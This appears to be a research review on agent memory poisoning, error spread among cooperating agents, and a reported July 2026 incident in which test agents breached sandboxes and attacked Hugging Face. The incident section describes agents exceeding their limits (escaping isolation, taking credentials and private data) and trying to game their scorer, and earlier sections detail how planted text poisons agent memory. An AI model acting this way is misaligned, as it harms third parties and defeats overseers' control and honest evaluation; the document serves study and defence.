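A false entry in persistent memory can last for months, whereas the harm from a rule dropped from a summary is usually limited to one run. The agent treats the entry as something it knows, even though its source, such as a web page, a misunderstanding or a faulty run, is no longer in the context window.

### From a written note to an action

A memory entry goes through four stages. The agent or its harness writes it, a store keeps it, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it.

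*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that agents write to memory. A user's message or a text the agent reads can contain an instruction to remember something, or the developer can instruct the agent to save whatever seems relevant. Some harnesses also move part of the history into long-term storage during compaction, and some agents turn a finished task into a procedure they can reuse. Except when it follows an explicit request, the model decides what to keep, and typically nothing checks that decision before the entry is stored.

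Memory systems also differ in how they retrieve entries. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT puts all stored memories into the context, while Mem0, a memory tool for developers, searches for the entries most similar to the user's request.

Let w be the chance that the agent writes a false entry, r the chance that a later session retrieves it, and a the chance that the model acts on it once retrieved. The chance of harm in any one later session is

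w × r × a

If r and a stay constant and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n later sessions is

w × [1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ]

The write rate is outside the brackets because the agent writes the entry only once. If it doesn't write the entry, the entry can't cause errors in later sessions.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent that guessed from a file name that prices_old.csv was obsolete writes this down, a 20% chance that a later session about prices retrieves the note, and a 50% chance that the agent then relies on the note instead of opening the file. Any one session has a 5% chance of producing a wrong price, but the chance of at least one wrong price over 20 sessions is 44%. If somebody deletes the note after five sessions, that chance stays at about 20%. Halving the retrieval rate lowers the 20-session chance to 32%, and halving the write rate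 lowers it to 22%.

### Errors that no attacker caused

Some entries are true when the agent writes them and become false later. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information invalidated a stored fact without explicitly contradicting it. Models that recognised an outdated memory did not always apply the new fact, and questions that assumed the old fact easily misled them. The models found changes that affected several entries especially hard to handle. For example, an agent may learn that a user has moved to another city, update the address, and keep recommending a gym near the old address.

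An entry can also be accurate but unsuited to the task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested five memory systems on 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory, and found 115 failures in which a stored entry had visibly influenced the wrong decision. Agents applied an old solution to the wrong component, extended it beyond what the task needed, or kept following it when the results contradicted it. This selection of tasks exaggerates the harm, because memory could not improve on a perfect record. The benchmark also recorded gains from memory on tasks that agents consistently failed without it.

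Agents also copy their own faulty work. Many store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Each agent started several times from the same 100 or 180 examples, each time with a different rule for adding new ones. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

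| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents worse and barely affected the third. The health-records agent got 13% of its answers right this way, so nearly nine in ten of the examples it added were wrong. It retrieved four examples for each new question. Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored work is good, but it can also repeat stored mistakes.

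The strictest rule for adding entries to memory worked best, but it relied on correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has. The practical substitute was to have a language model approve entries, and with it the driving agent performed worse than when no entries were added.

Deleting a bad entry may not end its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which an agent stores a wrong rule, follows it in a new task, and then derives the same rule again from the record of that task. The record still contains the actions the rule caused, even if somebody has since deleted the rule.

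The evidence for this loop is an association between earlier and later rules, and the paper's title overstates its main results. The researchers tested three models on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments. Agents that stored only records of past runs did better than an agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and task. Agents that stored both records and rules did worse than the agent without memory in just one combination, scoring 7.2% against 9.4% on science tasks. The researchers' own method keeps the records, derives new advice from them for each task and then discards the advice. It scored highest in seven of the nine combinations, which suggests that storing conclusions can hurt performance even when memory as a whole helps.

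### Entries that an attacker plants

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content stored in an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. In most of the 2026 studies, the attacker cannot access the memory directly but controls something the agent reads during ordinary work, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and words it so that the agent stores a false fact or preference. The agent needs to read the text only once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in such material hijack an agent, works only while the text is in the context window.

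Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three rates separately. They combined 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and searched automatically for reusable wording that made models store them. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of the entries meant to change its later actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. The harness accounts for part of the difference, because GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in harnesses that imitated Claude's or Gemini's.

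The researchers then planted entries meant to change the agent's actions among ordinary ones and started new sessions in a simulated environment. When the user's request concerned a related subject, a separate model that selects memories retrieved the planted entry 94% to 98% of the time. Once it was retrieved, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. For unrelated requests, the retrieval rate was 13% to 18% and the action rate 6% to 17%. A planted entry can therefore have no effect for months, until the user raises a related subject.

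For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the product of the three rates for related requests is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%, and for GPT-5.4 it is 79%. In end-to-end tests, attacks succeeded in 3% to 66% of related action tasks, depending on the model, so multiplying separately measured rates gives only a rough estimate.

An agent's design, as well as its model, affects how often it stores planted content and is later influenced by it. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. HERMES, which saves information more freely, stored the planted content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. In a later session on a related subject, stored content influenced HERMES 65% of the time and OpenClaw 17%.

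Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. HERMES loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks in memory only when the model starts a search. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single feature. In some tests, the researchers gave the agent the document directly, labelled as outside material, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

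*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a matched control, running 1,227 cases on ten models with and without the planted content and repeating everything five times. Without the planted content, the models gave the right answer 94% of the time. With it, their answers shifted to the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases, with GPT-4o at the low end and the newer GPT-5 at the high end.

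Entries that looked harmless when the agent stored them changed its answers more often than an openly false one did. A single, openly false record changed the answer in 45% of cases. Several records that were each plausible but misleading in combination changed it in 52%, even though the agent had to retrieve them together. Entries that mattered only when a particular routine task came up changed it in 77%.

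*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a planted text over longer sequences of work. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna read the text once, in its first session, then did ordinary tasks in later sessions, using one of five memory systems. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks. When the researchers tuned the text's wording to each memory system, the range was 9% to 46%.

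The memory systems differed most in how often they retrieved the planted text after storing it. Graphiti stored some form of the untuned text in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions, because its search returns short statements about relations between things, and these often left out the planted content. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved it in 90% of later sessions.

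### Success rates in a memory that is already in use

Many poisoning tests start with an empty or nearly empty memory, which favours the attacker. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues examined this problem in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) by retesting MINJA, a 2025 attack in which an ordinary user poisons a shared memory just by asking the agent questions. MINJA's reported success rate of over 95% measured how often the false content got into memory. The agent then gave wrong answers about 70% of the time.

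The retest used a health-records agent whose memory all staff shared. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers stored six ordinary entries, two about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. The injection rate on Llama stayed at almost 100%, so a high injection rate alone is weak evidence of harm.

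The agent retrieved only three entries per question, and ordinary entries mostly displaced or outweighed the false one. When the researchers increased this to ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The experiment covered one pair of patients and two small, older models, so the exact figures may not apply to other agents.

Yang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with a newer model. They first filled each memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. The agent then carried out the attacker's aim in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The rate was highest with Memora, where the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

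If every session had carried the same independent risk, an average run, with about 21 later sessions, would have had a 68% chance of at least one success. The difference suggests that successes cluster in certain runs. In tests without the ordinary conversations, the risk also fell as sessions passed in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the context. Its agents still carried out the attacker's aim in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

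### Evidence from shipped products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. They had picked attacks that already worked in their experiments, so these figures show that the products were vulnerable, but not how often attacks succeed in general. The figures also cover only whether the assistants stored the false memory.

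Security researchers have reported the problem in other products. Dash and colleagues list 2025 reports by the researcher Johann Rehberger on Google's Gemini and by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on Amazon Bedrock. They also list *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team on attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

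Researchers looking for weaknesses produced the Gemini and Bedrock reports, though Dash and colleagues call these cases real-world incidents. The academic studies that cite the three reports mention no identified victims or losses. The reports are good evidence that attackers can poison the memory of shipped products, but weak evidence that such attacks have caused harm.

### Defences and their cost

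Filters can check incoming text before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to stop prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained suspicious patterns such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. DataFilter caught 23% and flagged 53% of harmless texts, which would make an agent nearly useless. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning didn't improve it, probably because a false company policy can look exactly like a true one.

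Developers can also instruct the model not to store anything that outside documents ask it to remember. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 still stored 97% of the false preferences and beliefs when given a plain instruction to this effect. An automatically optimised version cut the rate to 6% or less on all six models, but when the attackers adapted to it, the rate on Kimi-K2.6 rose from 6% to 65%. The instructions interfered little with ordinary use, since the models still saved memories when users asked them to directly.

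Checking each new entry before storage did better in tests by Gao and colleagues. A consistency check cut the share of shifted answers from 63% to 20%. With this check, the share was 5% for single false records but 28% for entries that mattered only in a particular task, because nothing in such an entry looks wrong when the agent stores it. Combining checks at storage and retrieval cut the overall share to 11% and lowered accuracy without an attack only from 94.4% to 93.8%. With a filter for statistically unusual text, accuracy fell to 61% and answers still shifted in 59% of attacks.

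The same defence can be too strict with one model and too lax with another. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score, based partly on a language model's judgement, and stored only entries with a high score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. All 54 poisoned entries had the maximum score, so a later filter based on the same score would have kept them.

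The comparison between HERMES and OpenClaw suggests that writing less to memory would also help. But Dash and colleagues compared only how vulnerable the two agents were, so the effect of a more cautious memory on an agent's usefulness remains unmeasured.

### Six questions about a stored entry

Most of these defences check whether an entry looks harmful. Ding and colleagues propose six broader questions, which also apply to honest mistakes. The table applies them to the note about the old price list.

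| Question | What it asks | The note that prices_old.csv is obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits the entry to influence an action? | Nobody approved it |
| Scope | For which users, tasks, tools and period does it hold? | The agent wrote it while clearing a folder and used it to quote a price |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace, expire or lock it? | Restoring the file did not change it |
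| Provenance | Which source, time and processing steps produced it? | It does not mention that the agent never opened the file |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo what followed from it? | Nothing connects it to the wrong quote |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | It is a guess that the agent followed like a policy |

Research covers these questions unevenly. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 160 deal with mutability but only 72 with authority. Ding and colleagues accept that developers have good reason to neglect such controls when state is truly disposable, since a wrong preference is easy to overwrite and an assistant with a single trusted user hardly needs a permission system for its notes. They do not accept this reasoning where an agent both keeps an entry and takes consequential actions based on it. Entries are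 hard to sort into these two groups in advance. The price note looked disposable when the agent wrote it, and became consequential only when a colleague asked for a quote.

Provenance has some experimental support. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) tested a system called WikiTrace, which links every stored lesson to the run it came from. WikiTrace did better on all the benchmarks than the same lessons without links, and it caused fewer failures on tasks the agent could otherwise solve. A link lets the agent check a lesson but does not itself verify it. In the price-list case, an agent that followed the link would find a folder listing and a deletion, but no sign that anyone had read the file. However, WikiTrace puts every lesson into the prompt, so the prompt grows with the memory.

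The damage from a false entry is easier to undo if someone finds the entry early. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from what the agent retrieved, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct again. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent copied false content into new entries as it recorded later sessions. With A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved the untuned planted content retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting only the original at that point would not have been enough.

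## How errors spread between cooperating agents

A false memory entry can mislead later sessions of the same agent. In a group of agents, a false statement can mislead several of them within one run, because one agent's output becomes part of another's input. In the price-list example, three sub-agents repeated the lead agent's guess, and their agreement looked like confirmation. But a second agent can also catch the first one's mistake. Whether a group makes wrong results more or less likely depends on which agents read which outputs and what evidence they can check them against.

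### Four arrangements and their arithmetic

In a chain, such as a planner, then a programmer, then a reviewer, each agent works on what the previous one produced. A lead agent hands out sub-tasks to workers and combines their results, as in Anthropic's research system. Independent workers never see each other's output, and a program simply joins their results. In a debate, agents read each other's answers over several rounds and revise their own until they agree or vote.

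Suppose five independent workers each prepare one part of a report, and each part has a 5% chance of containing an error. If a program merges the parts without checking them, the report is correct only if all five parts are, so it is wrong 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of the time, 4.5 times the rate for one worker. If a lead agent catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the chance of an error in each part falls to 1%, and the report is wrong 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of the time.

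The factor of 4.5 compares the error rate for a whole report with the rate for one of its five parts. A single agent that wrote all five parts with the same 5% error rate per part would also get the report wrong 22.6% of the time. The extra errors come from the extra work, so splitting a job among agents increases errors only if those agents make more mistakes than a single agent would, for instance because they lack each other's context.

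The 4.9% figure also holds only if the lead agent makes no mistakes of its own. If it introduces an error 5% of the time while combining the parts, the report is wrong 9.7% of the time. The table extends the example to other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| One agent, one part | 5% |
| Five parts, merged without a check | 22.6% |
| Five parts, lead agent repairs 80% of errors | 4.9% |
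| The same, but the lead agent adds errors of its own 5% of the time | 9.7% |
| Chain of five, each agent adds errors 5% of the time and repairs 80% of inherited ones | 6.2% |
| Five agents do the same task and vote, with independent errors | 0.1% |
| Five agents do the same task and vote, but all make the same errors | 5% |

The last two rows, like the Towers of Hanoi experiment, show that agreement in a vote is evidence of a correct answer only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

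### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements under controlled conditions. Its most quoted finding is that independent workers amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator limits the factor to 4.4. The experiments do not show that independent workers produce 17 times as many wrong results.

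The researchers, mostly at Google, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. They tested a single agent, the three group arrangements other than the chain, and a hybrid in which workers report to a lead agent and also message each other. Groups had three workers, plus a lead agent in the arrangements that use one. Every arrangement got the same tools, prompts and total budget. The independent workers' results were joined without comparison or a vote.

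Kim and colleagues define two error factors. The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They describe the trace-level factor as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the tokens in the run logs. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, shown in the table beside task-level factors calculated from the average success rates.

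| Arrangement | Average success | Factor from run logs | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Lead agent with workers | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The task-level factor measures how much more likely a group is than one agent to deliver a wrong result. Independent workers failed 18% more often than one agent, and the other arrangements failed about as often as one agent. The factor could not have reached 17.2 or even 4.4, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so a group that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.9.

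Kim and colleagues report a task-level factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their success rates imply. The averages in the table appear to cover only four of the six benchmarks. Including the other two gives about 1.14 for independent workers and 1.03 for a lead agent with workers, which doesn't change the conclusion.

It is unclear what the run-log factor measures. The article gives no formula for it, and its introduction describes the 17.2 differently, as individual mistakes that cascade to the final output. Independent workers have the highest factor, even though they exchange no messages and the article reports a 0% rate of coordination failures for them. In a statistical model of all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658). This is weak evidence for or against an effect, because each arrangement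 has only one value for the factor, so the statistical model can hardly separate the factor's effect from those of other differences between arrangements.

The study gives better evidence that checking matters. In its breakdown of errors by type, independent workers left out information they needed 24.1% of the time, about as often as single agents. The rate was 8.3% with a lead agent and 11.2% in a debate. Fewer omissions barely raised the success rate, though, probably because the agents' messages used up part of the same budget. The hybrid arrangement used the most messages, and 12.4% of its errors or steps involved misunderstandings between agents, compared with 1.8% for a lead agent with workers.

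### A planted error in six agent frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false statement through groups of three or four agents. They built the groups with six popular frameworks, two for each of three arrangements: chains, lead agents with workers, and groups in which every agent reads the whole conversation. They put the false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in one agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it.

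In the chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In groups with a lead agent, adoption jumped once the lead agent accepted the notice and passed it to the workers. In the shared conversations, nearly every agent had adopted it within three messages. By the end, all agents had adopted it in five of the six frameworks, as had 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Several groups included a reviewer, but the reviewers didn't stop the notice from spreading.

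This shows how fast a statement spreads once an agent has accepted it, but not how often groups accept false statements in general. Agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions, and nothing the other agents could see contradicted the notice. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message without any supporting language. In most combinations of framework and task, the claim reached the final result in few or no runs, although in one combination it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the wording made the claim look like an official requirement, it reached the final result in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth, CrewAI.

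How far a notice spread also depended on where it was planted. In the two frameworks with a lead agent, a notice planted with the lead agent reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A lead agent can thus filter its workers' errors, but no agent filters the lead agent's errors. This fits the 95 failed runs, where the mistake was often in the plan or the task description.

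Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. If β is the chance that one affected colleague's message makes an agent adopt the claim, and the agent reads k affected colleagues, its chance of adopting the claim in that round is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

β is the chance that an agent adopts a claim after reading one affected colleague. Its estimated value is 0.37 in groups where every agent reads every other, which gives an agent that reads three affected colleagues a 75% chance of adopting the claim. The estimate comes from a test in which agents passed on a meaningless codeword, so it describes copying rather than belief. The formula also treats each message as a separate chance to persuade, even when all three colleagues got the claim from the same source.

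The researchers also propose an early-warning rule that a claim should spread if β × ρ is greater than δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim and ρ measures how strongly messages multiply as they circulate. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone reads everyone and 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a lead agent. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 because messages never come back, so the rule predicts no spread. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain. The researchers call the rule a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

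Their claim that errors become harder to correct over time also has little support. They counted how many rounds of false content had built up before a correction. The count was 1.0 when the correction came at message 2, 2.9 at message 4 and 3.9 at message 6. It grows with any delay, so it does not show that late corrections fail more often.

### Checking claims before they reach the next agent

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that intercepts every message between the agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against outside sources, depending on how strict the operator wants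 it to be.

In tests with planted false claims on three frameworks, a defence that detects and blocks such claims kept them out of the final result in 89% of runs on its fastest setting and 94% on its strictest. When each agent only reviewed its own message before sending it, the figure was 32%. A version of the defence that detected false claims but did not block them kept only 3.1% of final results free of them, about the same as no defence (2.2%).

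The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens for each usable, uncontaminated result, compared with 21,200 for the fastest and 12,700 for self-review. It also worked less well on LangGraph, where it kept 77% of results clean when tested with one kind of planted claim.

The outside source in these tests was a knowledge base that the researchers had built, but an ordinary company may have no record that shows whether a claim is true. Without one, the claim that prices_old.csv is obsolete would come out as uncertain. The program could warn the sub-agents, but it could refute the claim only if somebody had written down that the billing software reads the file.

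### When later agents correct the error

Errors can also shrink as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three language models that answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored each claim's lack of factual support from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a language model as judge.

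In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-model chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. From one answer to the next, later models corrected or weakened individual claims in 54.6% of cases and made them worse in 7.3%. In another 15.2%, the next model deleted the claim or spoiled one that had been right.

These deletions and false corrections help explain why the answers did not become more accurate. Shortening an answer can remove unsupported claims without making it more correct. Factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, compared with 0.792 for a single model. A single model that could look up documents scored highest, at 0.798.

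A bigger problem is that the models evidently always ran in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, because each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, whatever it reads beforehand. Running the same chains in a different order would show whether the model or its position explains the difference. The single model used for comparison also has the same score as GPT-5.3 (0.418), so the comparison is partly between different models.

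The planted notice spread almost everywhere, while many unsupported claims about photosynthesis disappeared. This is probably because the models' training covered photosynthesis well enough for them to detect a mistake, but didn't cover where a particular company keeps its data. The notice also had the authority of an instruction, whereas the chains passed on ordinary answers. No experiment has varied these two factors separately. If the explanation based on training is right, a second agent helps least with facts that only the first agent has seen, such as the contents of a folder, unless it can check them itself.

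### Do stronger models correct each other less?

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of using several agents shrank as models improved, and leading models working alone often outperformed teams. Some of their own results fit this pattern. On software repair, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a team made up of a lead agent and workers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% alone and 70% in such a team. Each figure covers only 20 tasks, so Claude's drop could easily be chance.

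The results from Kim and colleagues don't show that stronger models are worse at correcting each other. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on a given task, which leaves less to correct, and coordination still adds overhead. Kim and colleagues didn't give models each other's wrong answers and count how many they caught, or measure how often two strong models make the same mistake. A direct test of the claim would need both.

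Their test of three newer models suggests that the gain from working in a group depends on how well the model does the task alone. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash score the same on a general capability index. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best group arrangement, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Picking the best of four arrangements after seeing the results inflates the group scores, but it does so for all three models.

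Mixing different models could in principle make their errors less alike, but the results for 13 mixed groups on the same benchmark were disappointing. Mixed groups with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed debates scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in each group.

### When several agents do better than one

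The averages in the scaling study combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, a lead agent with workers succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. This cut the failure rate by 43%. Separate workers could read company filings, search for regulatory news and assess the effect on operations without waiting for one another.

On Minecraft planning tasks, the same arrangement halved the success rate, from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent workers reached only 17.0%. In one example, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. In the group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. Each step depended on the one before, so splitting the work only added messages.

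The fixed token budget made groups of agents look worse than they might in practice, because every message left fewer tokens for the task. Companies that use several agents usually accept higher costs. Anthropic's research system outperformed a single agent in the company's own test, but some of that gain may come from the extra computation.

Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less firmly. The term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents has a p-value of 0.105 once the model allows for results from the same benchmark being related. The result that holds up in their stricter tests is only that tasks which are easier for one agent are also easier for groups. The threshold is still a reasonable rough guide, and it matched the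 results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line work.

Their formula for choosing an arrangement is less reliable on new models. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back from the original data. For the three newer models, it always recommended the hybrid, which was never the best arrangement.

All these experiments scored the final result, so a lead agent had a chance to catch errors first. When workers act on the outside world, the lead agent may not have that chance, so reducing harm as well as wrong results requires a check before each external effect. The scaling study also tested groups of three to nine agents, which provides little evidence about much larger groups, such as those in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

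## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone formed a group nobody had planned, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In the experiments on cooperating agents, by contrast, researchers built the groups and chose who could read whose messages.

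The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees wrote the METR report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products to measure the most its models could do. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol,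 which is publicly available.

The sandboxes' isolation failed because they shared an internal service for installing software. The agents used this service to leave each other messages and, through security flaws, to reach the internet.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was unsolvable left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

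The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, when the company locked out the remaining agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but that did not undo the copying.

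Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and it acknowledged this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

### Impossible tasks and the apparent motive

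For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Unsolved tasks are not necessarily impossible, but according to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

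OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up and were more likely to use the message board the longer it let them work. A person given a broken task could report it, but these agents had a large budget, a score to earn and no training that reliably taught them to stop.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task. They didn't rely on this method because ExploitGym's published description led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. As in many of the 95 failed runs, the work was based on an early assumption that nobody tested, but here hundreds of agents shared it.

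METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked, more than by stealing answers. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help them get an illegitimate answer past the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that some agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or shared credentials and infrastructure. OpenAI's post emphasizes the search for solutions more, though it also describes the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

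The evidence for the agents' motive is their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. This is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's apology because they wrote it before acting. It also shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. But a model's written reasoning may be incomplete.

METR was fairly sure of what the agents did but less sure why they did it. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so it left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the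 viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that they had misled it, although it noticed no specific case.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six closely follow questions from an earlier METR post. They added the seventh, on whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour, at OpenAI's request. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The investigation covered neither how the behaviour arose in training nor why OpenAI was slow to respond.

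### Thousands of agents at once

Rare behaviour becomes likely to occur at least once when many agents run. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would open an improvised message board. A batch of 20,000 independent runs would then have an 86% chance of producing at least one board (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰), and the other agents would only have to find it. The real rate is unknown, but the agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier.

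Through the board, one agent's discovery also changed what hundreds of others did. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and posted them. The next morning the same agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, though some may have taken part only briefly.

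A few agents assigned much of the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator. But most of its assignments concerned the scorer, and other agents coordinated the attack.

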